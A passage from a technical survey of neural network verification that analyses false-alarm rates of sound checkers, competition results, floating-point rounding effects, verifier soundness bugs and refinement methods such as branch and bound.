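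β-CROWN also shows how much the lower limit depends on the verifier in step 3. If it had been the strongest verifier available, the false share of α-CROWN's alarms on CNN-small ADV would have been somewhere between 2.5% and 98.5%, which is almost no information. On CNN-A-Adv the range would have been 12% to 63%. A low lower limit may therefore mean only that nobody had a good enough verifier. A weak attack has the opposite effect, since it leaves the upper limit too high.

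All of these percentages count misclassified images as real failures. Someone who already knows which images the network gets wrong may prefer to leave them out, which raises the share of alarms that are false. For example, if CNN-A-Adv classified 75% of the images correctly, the correctly classified images that α-CROWN flagged would make up 74.5% of all images. False alarms would still make up between 48.5% and 63% of all images, so between 65% and 85% of the remaining alarms would be false. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same checker if they treat misclassified images differently.

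The ranges also don't include sampling error. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests samples of 200 images. With 200 images, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The range of 49% to 63% holds for the images tested, but the range for all images of the same kind is wider.

### False alarms under per-pixel perturbations

Euclidean limits are unusually hard for α-CROWN, which encloses rounded sets in boxes, so these rates may not apply to properties that let each pixel vary independently. Maleki and Adibi tested that case, though with a different checker. They compared a loose checker that used linear programming with a strong one that used a semidefinite relaxation, on two MNIST networks that each had one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

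On the first network, the loose checker proved 42% of the images safe and flagged the other 58%. The strong checker proved 88% safe, and a PGD attack succeeded on another 10%. Of all the images, then, 46% were false alarms, 10% were real alarms, and 2% were flagged but undecided. Between 79% and 83% of the alarms were false, depending on the undecided images.

On the second network, the loose checker proved 82% of the images safe and flagged only 18%. The strong checker again proved 88% safe, and the attack succeeded on the remaining 12%, so a third of the loose checker's alarms were false. This network had been trained with the same kind of linear relaxation that the loose checker used, which probably explains why so few safe images raised an alarm. All the percentages are even, so the sample may have been as small as 50 images, in which case three of nine alarms were false.

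In the exact-solver experiment by Salman and colleagues, described earlier, at least 42% of the alarms for another MNIST network were false, even with the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.

Maleki and Adibi also show why the strongest verifier shouldn't just replace the weaker one. In another MNIST test, the linear checker proved 14% of the images safe and the semidefinite checker proved 22%. Together they proved 36%, so they had no images in common. In theory, the semidefinite checker should prove every image that the linear one can, but its solver often failed to converge. The attack showed that at most 48% of the images could be safe. With between 36% and 48% of the images safe, between 26% and 40% of the linear checker's alarms were false. Using the semidefinite checker's 22% instead of the combined 36% would have reduced the lower limit on false alarms to 9%.

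Running the strong verifier only on flagged images can save a lot of time. The semidefinite checker took an average of 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor. When Maleki and Adibi ran it only on the images that the linear checker had flagged, the average over all images fell to 191 minutes on the first network and 59 minutes on the second. These are 58% and 18% of the original time, matching the shares of images flagged. The averages exclude the linear checker's running time, which was far shorter. Running an attack before the strong verifier would save more time, because the verifier could skip any image for which the attack found an adversarial example.

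### Why the false share varies so much

In these examples, about 26% to 98.5% of the alarms are false. The share depends partly on how loosely the checker overapproximates and partly on how many inputs are actually unsafe.

Suppose a share h of the inputs is safe, and the checker fails to prove a share m of those safe inputs. It raises false alarms on hm of all inputs. Because it is sound, it also flags every unsafe input, which adds 1 − h. So

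false share of alarms = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

The share of alarms that are false depends on how many inputs are safe, even when the checker's precision stays the same. For a checker that fails on 10% of safe inputs, about 91% of alarms are false if 99% of the inputs are safe, but only about 9% are if half the inputs are safe.

The miss rate m is better for comparing checkers. On CNN-A-Adv, α-CROWN missed about 99% of the safe images, whichever end of the range is correct. On Maleki and Adibi's two networks, the linear checker missed about 52% and 7%. The false share is more useful for deciding what to do about an alarm. As developers fix real problems, h rises and a growing share of the remaining alarms is false, even if the checker hasn't changed.

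### Competition results

The annual verification competition gives results for many more tools and tasks. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended track. An instance is one network with a property and a time limit.

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered (of 16) | Reported as proved | Reported as violated |
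|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 1,122 | 317 |

Some entries in the "proved" column are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds when the confidence level is high enough, and NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scores also change slightly if the organisers allow for rounding errors in counterexamples.

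The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular-track instances, leaving 124 (4.6%) undecided. Of these, 71 came from a CIFAR-100 benchmark, 27 from one proposed by the CORA team, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, 36% of instances were undecided.

On benchmarks where the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled every instance, its answers show whether the property held in the instances that other tools left open. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances, each a check of whether a small network gives the same class to every point in a box around reworded versions of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found violations in 647. PyRAT found all 647 violations but proved only 331 instances, so the property held in all 102 that it left open. NNV left 732 open, and the property held in 261 of them, or 36%. On a malware classification benchmark, NNV left 97 of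 150 open, and the property held in 82 of those, or 85%. The share of a tool's open instances in which the property holds can therefore more than double from one benchmark to another. Some of these instances may have ended in a crash or a timeout rather than an explicit alarm, but the user still gets no answer about a property that holds.

These figures shouldn't be taken as the rate a developer would see in practice, because the benchmarks' proposers largely decide how hard the instances are and how many are real violations. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove and kept a limited number of known violations, around 18%, so plain CROWN would flag every remaining instance. Based on the winner's results, between 50% and 86% of those alarms would be false on CIFAR-100 and between 69% and 81% on TinyImageNet, though these ranges depend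 partly on how many violations the proposers chose to keep.

Other benchmarks are selected in different ways:

- A benchmark of vision transformers excludes both the instances that a basic checker can prove and those that a PGD attack can break. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 and found no violations.
- Relusplitter rewrites existing networks so that more of their ReLUs are unstable, while leaving the function they compute unchanged. α,β-CROWN settled about 78% of its instances.
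- SoundnessBench contains only violated properties, with counterexamples hidden where attacks are unlikely to find them.

The conditions are unusual too. The time limits within each benchmark can total at most six hours, so each instance gets 20 seconds in safeNLP and 116 seconds in ACAS Xu. Each team chooses its tool's settings, often separately for each benchmark, whereas a developer with an unfamiliar network doesn't have settings tuned by the people who wrote the tool. Tool teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track.

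The scoring also rewards caution. The 2025 competition used the same points as the 2026 rules described earlier, so a tool that guesses "holds" with probability p of being right can expect 10p − 150(1 − p) points. This is positive only if p is above 93.75%, so a tool with a lower chance of being right should normally answer "unknown", which scores zero. That rule is sensible for a competition about proofs, but it means that a tool loses only the ten points it could have earned when it raises a false alarm. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The 1,080 instances of safeNLP therefore count as much in total as the 12 instances of a benchmark on control systems, and the total score can't be converted into an error rate.

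### Networks that steer a physical system

The results so far concern a network that runs once, but a controller runs repeatedly. It reads the state of a vehicle or machine, chooses an action, and reads the new state a moment later. To prove that the system stays safe, a checker must enclose every state the system can reach at each step. The enclosure from one step becomes the set of possible inputs for the next, so any overestimate carries forward and can grow.

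A system with a single number x as its state shows how quickly this can happen. The controller computes u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x, and the next state is x − 0.5u, so the state halves at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and the checker uses intervals. It correctly finds that u lies between −1 and 1. But when it computes the next state, it treats u and x as independent and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The next range is −2.25 to 2.25. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range extends to about 58 on either side. The checker would therefore raise a false alarm for almost any useful limit on x.

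Practical tools track the link between u and x. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the controller's output by linear functions of the state and combines these with a polynomial description of the motion. The relaxations inside the network and the approximations in the physics still leave some surplus. If this surplus widens the new range in the example by a fraction e of the old one, each step multiplies the width by 0.5 + e. When e is below 0.5, the controller shrinks the set faster than the surplus enlarges it, so the surplus does little harm, but when e is above 0.5, the set grows without limit. Wider sets also make more ReLUs unstable, which increases e, so a computed set can stay tight for many steps and then suddenly grow very large.

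The number of steps also matters. If the computed set widens by 1% per step, it is about 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four checkers of such systems: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks included adaptive cruise control, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft. The controllers were small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. On five tasks, at least one tool tried and failed to reach a verdict.

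| Task | No verdict from | Proved by | Status of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | False |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | CORA, CROWN-Reach | False |
| Navigation, standard controller | JuliaReach | CORA, CROWN-Reach | False |
| CartPole | CROWN-Reach | CORA, for a smaller set of starting states | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | CORA, JuliaReach | None | Undecided |

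The last column comes from the sorting procedure at the start of this section, using other tools' proofs instead of a single strongest verifier. The CartPole row is based on the assumption that CartPole is the task CROWN-Reach lists as "Balancing".

The work needed to settle the false alarms varied widely. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took nearly 14 minutes. On the quadrotor, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide as the benchmark requires, although its simulations suggested the controller was correct for the full ranges.

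This kind of sorting works only if the tools check the same system. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the benchmarks have it act at fixed intervals. immrax found a violation on the single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, so the proofs don't show that the violation is a false alarm.

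CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and state makes the task difficult, and that the high frequency of the control steps may make the tools' enclosures looser. The step counts fit this explanation. With a controller latency of 0.02 seconds, the 10-second task has about 500 steps, while none of the other tasks has more than 50. The requirement also leaves very little room for overapproximation, because the cart starts up to 0.1 from the centre of its track and must stay within 0.001 of it from 8 seconds onward. CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40% as wide as specified in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of the full set by volume.

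In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the task's difficulty to this limit, the only nonlinear safety requirement in the competition. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed grew very rapidly over time.

The starting states probably add to the difficulty. The fastest permitted starting speed is about 0.396, and the limit at the closest permitted distance is about 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% would cross the limit at the start. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to about 0.198 and leaves far more room for overestimation.

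## Testing whether a flagged violation is real

When a checker raises an alarm and supplies a candidate input, the quickest test is to run the real network on that input. In the two-ReLU example from earlier, the candidate x = 0.5 is not a real violation, because the network's output there is y = 0.5, below the limit of 0.6.

A candidate counterexample that fails usually comes from a loose relaxation, but a software bug can also cause it. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them, according to its developer's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

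### Why a refuted candidate does not clear the alarm

Suppose the limit on y were 0.4 instead of 0.6. The property would then be false, because every x between 0.4 and 0.6 gives an output above 0.4. CROWN's upper bound, 0.5x + 0.5, is highest at x = 1, so a checker using it would return that input as the candidate. The network outputs 0 at x = 1, so the candidate is spurious even though the network violates the property at other inputs.

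An attack that starts from the candidate finds the violation. At x = 1, the output rises as x falls, so projected gradient descent (PGD) moves x downward. With steps of 0.1, it reaches x = 0.5 after five steps, where the output is 0.5.

An attack's success can depend on where it starts. When x is below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and the output is flat, so an attack that starts at −0.5 has no slope to follow and never moves. A random start has an even chance of landing in this flat half, but the chance that ten random starts all land there is only 1 in 1,024, so attacks usually restart many times. The checker's candidate is a sensible extra starting point, though there may not be a real violation nearby.

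With the original limit of 0.6, the same attack reaches an output of 0.5 and stops. This result is correct, but the attack alone can't show that no higher output exists.

### Why tools attack first and prove second

NNV searches for a counterexample before it attempts any proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool from the 2026 competition, does the same. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the question. Agate runs its attack and proof search in parallel.

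Trying an attack before a proof saves time because no sound method can prove a false property, so without an attack, a tool may keep trying until the time limit. Suppose a share v of properties is violated, each failed proof attempt lasts T seconds, and an attack finds every violation. Attacking first then saves time on average if the attack takes less than vT seconds. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has a limit of 100 seconds and known violations in about 18% of its instances, so an attack of up to about 18 seconds would save time under these assumptions.

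A concrete counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can check it by running the network on the input, while trusting a proof requires trusting the code that produced it.

If the tool has already run an attack, the alarms that reach the developer are the ones for which that attack found no violation, so repeating it will probably add little. Running more restarts, using a different search method or starting from the checker's candidate counterexample has a better chance of finding a real violation. When the network is small enough for exact analysis, NNV can construct the complete set of violating inputs, which shows whether a violation is an isolated point or covers a wide region.

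### When the same input gives different answers

Running the network on a counterexample does not always show whether the violation is real. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

The organisers therefore scored the results twice. Under the first rule, a counterexample was valid only if the network violated the property when the organisers ran it on their own machine. The second rule also accepted near misses within a tolerance of 0.000001.

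| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, with tolerance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 433 |

The increase in these totals comes entirely from "proved" verdicts, not from false alarms. A looser rule accepts more counterexamples, and an accepted counterexample overrules every tool that reported the property as proved. Each tool's count of proved properties fell by the number in the last column, while its count of violations stayed the same. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, accounts for 382 of the 433 changes. The other 51 came from four tools designed mainly to produce real proofs.

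A tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong. The two-ReLU network never outputs more than 0.5, so the property y ≤ 0.5 holds. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, x = 0.5 counts as a violation because its output is within a millionth of the limit. The strict rule can instead reject a real violation if rounding on the organisers' machine makes it disappear.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input must satisfy the pre-condition exactly, and the organisers run it on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the post-condition, the violation takes precedence over any proof. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result does not take precedence over those of other tools. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers in a borderline case and both score points. The organisers acknowledge that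 fixing the software versions makes such cases reproducible but does not show which answer is right on other systems.

A developer can often avoid borderline cases by continuing an attack after it finds the first violation. If the limit is 0.4, the input x = 0.4000001 breaks it by a margin that rounding could erase, while x = 0.5 breaks it by 0.1, a violation that should hold on any machine.

### How rounding changes an output

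The activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary 32-bit code for it can return a smaller value for a larger x. At x = 15, the code returns 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the exact answer is about 0.00000001 higher, but the code returns 0.93749994.

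The error arises because a 32-bit number has only 24 significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 8 and 16 the gap is 2⁻²⁰, and the second input is three gaps above 15. Adding 1 gives a sum just above 16, where the gaps are twice as wide. The exact sum falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up. This makes the divisor slightly too large, and after the division is also rounded, the result is one gap below 0.9375.

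A checker that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, and a single pair of runs would contradict the proof.

The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because each 1 is lost to rounding, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so their outputs can differ. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five implementations of the same type of layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and found that their rounding errors usually differed.

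They also used these errors to find a misclassified image that a complete verifier had ruled out. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, found a permitted variation that was very close to being misclassified, and then made tiny random changes to that variation until the real network misclassified it.

Rounding seems to matter much less for ordinary images. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's scores can change. It calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of Euclidean length between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack failed to refute any test image's certificate.

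Lower precision and hostile changes to the weights make the problem worse. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009. Murray also added very large constants inside the 32-bit networks and subtracted their effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii, the attack refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10 after this change.

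A checker can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, but this may cause more false alarms. GPUPoly, a verifier that does this, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers that Murray tested at 32-bit precision. Murray's own method lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10.

For triage, the safest replay uses the same software, hardware and precision as the deployed system. A second run at higher precision helps show whether rounding could explain the result. If the two outputs differ by 0.000001 and the output exceeds the limit by 0.1, rounding is unlikely to explain the violation.

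### Invented and missed bugs in software verifiers

Software verifiers check the program that implements a network, so in principle they can account for rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each program comes with a property and a known answer, which is "safe" for 450 programs and "unsafe" for 462. For some programs, the researchers established the answer by trying every possible 32-bit input.

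With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers gave correct verdicts in 11% of cases on average and incorrect ones in 3%. The other 86% were inconclusive.

| Verifier | Correct | Invented bugs | Missed bugs | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
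| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

The 3% consists of 215 cases in which a verifier reported a bug in a safe program and 10 in which a verifier declared a faulty program safe. About 29% of reported bugs were false, compared with 4% of "safe" verdicts.

Many of the false alarms came from overapproximating mathematical functions. CBMC often lacks a full description of functions such as cosine, so it allows any return value, or any value in a plausible range. For cosine, that range is −1 to 1, whatever the input. Supplying the code of a standard mathematics library reduced CBMC's false alarms from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But it also gave the verifiers more code to analyse, and CPAChecker's false alarms rose from 0 to 17.

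CBMC also reported nonexistent bugs in programs that call no mathematical functions. Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples and confirmed that the outputs satisfied the property. They couldn't do the same for Pinaka, because it reports a bug without supplying an input. Timing is a weaker clue to whether a verdict is correct, because nearly all the incorrect verdicts arrived within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread over the full 15 minutes.

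Some of the programs came from the neural network verification competition, so their known counterexamples could be tested again after translation into C. Of 208 properties with known counterexamples, 206 still had at least one that worked. For the other two, all eleven counterexamples failed.

### Checking that a cleared alarm was really false

A new version of a checker may appear to prove more properties either because it raises fewer false alarms or because a bug makes it declare false properties proved. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, had such a bug in 2022 and 2023. On NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the 2023 version declared 555 programs safe, but 210 of them were unsafe. The developers discovered the bug only after releasing the first version of the benchmark.

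Ordinary benchmarks can miss bugs in verifiers because nobody knows whether the hardest properties hold. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set for vision transformers. No other tool had found a violation of any of these properties, but the organisers later found that Marabou's proofs were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for such errors. They trained each of 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen inputs by a small margin and to classify correctly any other inputs an attack found. They then ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. This left 206 false properties, each with a hidden counterexample that the attacks had missed.

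The counterexamples lie in very small pockets of the input space. On one network, where each input value could change by up to 0.5, shifting a counterexample by about 0.00026 per value was enough on average to restore the correct classification. Random sampling or gradient steps can easily miss pockets this small, even with thousands of attempts.

The benchmark exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers. On networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each marked up to 10 of 20 false properties as proved, depending on their settings. The 2023 version of Marabou marked 29 of 30 false properties as proved on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

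α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both calculate bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the averaging window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library silently produced wrong bounds. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share the code that computes the bounds, and this also applies when a developer uses a second verifier to label an alarm false.

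One way to guard against such errors is to run every new version of a checker on properties known to be false, such as those in SoundnessBench. Any "proved" verdict then means the checker has a bug. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, includes another check that works on any network. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the resulting values lie within the computed bounds. If a checker computed an upper bound of 0.4 for the first ReLU in the two-ReLU network, for example, running the network at x = 0.5 would expose the error, because that ReLU outputs 0.5 there. Sampling can still miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

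## Refining the analysis until the alarm clears

When the candidate input is spurious and attacks find nothing, the alarm can still be real or false. The checker can often determine which by refinement, tightening the overapproximation until the checker either proves the property or finds a real violation. The most common method is to split the problem into smaller cases.

### Splitting the two-ReLU example

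The example network computes y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and y must not exceed 0.6. The best upper bound on y from relaxing each ReLU separately was 0.75, so the alarm remained.

Now split the problem at x = 0. When x is at most 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. When x is at least 0, the first ReLU is active and equals x exactly, so it no longer needs a relaxation. Only the second ReLU is still unstable, and the upper bound becomes

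y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5, this bound is 0.5 for every x. The output is at most 0.5 in both halves, so the property holds and the alarm was false.

Looser methods need more pieces. CROWN's default slope of α = 0 gives y ≤ x on the right half, which reaches 1, so that half must be split again at x = 0.5. Both ReLUs are then stable in every piece and CROWN's bounds are exact. Interval arithmetic still fails between 0.5 and 1, because it combines the highest output of the first ReLU with the lowest output of the second. Halving the pieces that fail until none do gives six pieces in total.

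| Method | Pieces needed when splitting at x = 0 first |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2 |
| CROWN | 3 |
| Intervals | 6 |

The place of the first split matters too. If CROWN starts at x = 0.5 instead, two pieces are enough.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound repeats this process automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard version, which keeps a queue of unsolved cases:

1. Put the original problem in the queue.
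2. Take a case from the queue and compute p̂, the lowest value that the overapproximation allows for the safety margin.
3. If p̂ is positive, the case is proved, so discard it.
4. If p̂ is negative, run the real network on the candidate input. If the network violates the property, stop and report "violated".
5. If the candidate is spurious, choose an unstable ReLU and create two new cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is below 0. Add both to the queue.
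6. Repeat from step 2. If the queue is empty, report that the property holds.

The loop is sound because the two new cases always cover every input in the old one. It is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the search has fixed the sign of each ReLU's input, the remaining problem is linear. This argument holds only if the checker solves linear problems exactly. Interval arithmetic does not, as its failure between 0.5 and 1 shows.

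Every split replaces one case with two, so the number of cases can double at each level. Ten levels can produce 1,024 cases, and thirty can produce more than a billion.

The search often needs far fewer cases than this because one split can settle several ReLUs. In the example, fixing x at or below 0 also made the second ReLU inactive. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that solvers usually recompute the bounds within each case to find such ReLUs, which they then don't need to split on. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs, more than half of the searches produced between 50 and 1,000 cases. But their basic version solved only 276 of 690 problems within 1,000 seconds, so many of these searches were unfinished.

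A split can also make a bound looser. DeepPoly chooses its lower line for a ReLU's output h from the range of the input z. For a range of −2 to 3 it uses h ≥ z, and for −2 to 1 it uses h ≥ 0. At z = 1, the narrower range allows an output of 0, which the wider range excludes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often bounds get worse in α,β-CROWN, which adjusts its slopes after each split. On five networks, bounds got worse in 0.1% to 3.4% of the steps from a case to one of its halves.

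### Merging neurons and undoing the merges

Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse approximation and uses each spurious counterexample to decide which part to make more precise. It was already well established in other kinds of verification when *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applied it to neural networks by merging neurons.

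A neuron can push the output up through one connection and down through another. Elboher and colleagues first replace each neuron with up to four copies, so that each copy pushes the output in only one direction and has outgoing weights of only one sign. They can then merge copies of the same kind within a layer. If the copies push the output up as their values increase, the merged neuron gets the largest incoming weight from each source and the sum of the outgoing weights. The merged network's output is never below the original's, so a proof that the merged output stays under a limit also holds for the original.

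Suppose three neurons of this kind receive two non-negative inputs with weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The merged neuron has weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, but the merged network uses 4 for all three.

If (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample, the method finds the neuron that the merging distorted most. It scores each neuron by multiplying the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and taking the largest product. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the method separates the first neuron from the group and checks the new network. In the worst case, it undoes every merge and checks a network equivalent to the original.

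Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the version with merging solved 58 and plain Marabou solved 35. On the queries that both solved, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds (nearly 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds.

On 900 robustness queries for the same networks, merging reduced the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 seconds among the queries solved both with and without it. But merging solved only 805 queries, compared with 893 for plain Marabou, so a developer using it would have had more unresolved alarms.

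Liu and colleagues later added an operation that replaces a neuron with a constant bound on its value. In their small example from earlier, where merging raised an output from 5 to 15, this operation raises it only to 7. Their tool ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier tool. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), most leading tools now keep the whole network and refine its numerical bounds instead.

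### Refining only the spurious region

An alarm depends only on the part of the overapproximation that overlaps the forbidden region. In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) concentrate on this overlap. They assume that the property fails, add this assumption to the relaxation's constraints, and use linear programming to find which values remain possible.

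This clears the alarm in the two-ReLU example without any splitting. A violation would need y to exceed 0.6, and the triangle relaxation allows that only when x is between 0.2 and 0.6. In that range the first ReLU is always active, so it no longer needs a triangle. The relaxation then limits y to at most 0.5, so no violation is possible.

Yang and colleagues built a tool that first runs DeepPoly. If DeepPoly raises an alarm, the tool uses linear programming to narrow the ranges of the inputs and unstable ReLUs, then runs DeepPoly again with the new ranges. It repeats this up to five times for each wrong class it must rule out. They tested the tool on four networks, using 50 MNIST images for each and radii chosen to be difficult.

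| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved after refinement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 14 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 13 minutes |
| 6 × 100 | 19 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 28 minutes |
| 6 × 200 | 14 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 103 minutes |
| 9 × 200 | 25 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 149 minutes |

DeepPoly raised 128 alarms in these 200 checks, and refinement showed that at least 55 of them (43%) were false. The longest run took about 17 hours on a server with many processor cores, because linear programming is slow. The tool did not account for rounding errors, so its proofs apply only to exact arithmetic.

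### Choosing which ReLU to split

In branch and bound, a poor early split can make the solver repeat the same work in every case below it. *Learning to Split* gives an example in which splitting on one ReLU lets the solver discard a branch immediately. Splitting on another adds only x₁ ≤ x₂ to one branch and x₁ ≥ x₂ to the other, and the solver has to keep splitting.

Two standard rules for choosing which ReLU to split are BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB takes BaBSR's best candidates, tries splitting each one, and compares the resulting bounds before choosing.

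In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by simulating two levels of splits. This is slow, so they do it only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other ReLUs it stabilises. If it stabilises *a* ReLUs in one half and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilising five in each half scores about 2.3, while stabilising nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because the search has to finish both halves.

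The simulated splits can also provide information that is useful whichever ReLU the tool chooses to split on. If another ReLU is active in both halves of a simulated split, it is active throughout, so the tool never needs to split on it. Davis and colleagues report that their method solved up to 57% more instances than existing rules in Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose which ReLU to split. They compare each ReLU's relaxed and true outputs at that input, because a ReLU with a wide input range may have little error there. In their example, one ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at the counterexample, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0. The relaxation's upper line exceeds the true output by 1 for the first ReLU and by 2 for the second, so the second contributes more to the false alarm despite its narrower input range.

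The score for each ReLU is this gap multiplied by the ReLU's influence on the final bound. The score includes only errors from the upper line, since α-CROWN can adjust the slope of the lower one. Finding the counterexample takes almost no extra computation, because the checker already has a linear bound on the safety margin and can set each input to whichever end of its range makes that bound lowest.

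They tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN, with BaBSR as the main baseline and FSB as a reference.

| Network | Mean branches: BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB | Mean seconds: BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
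| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

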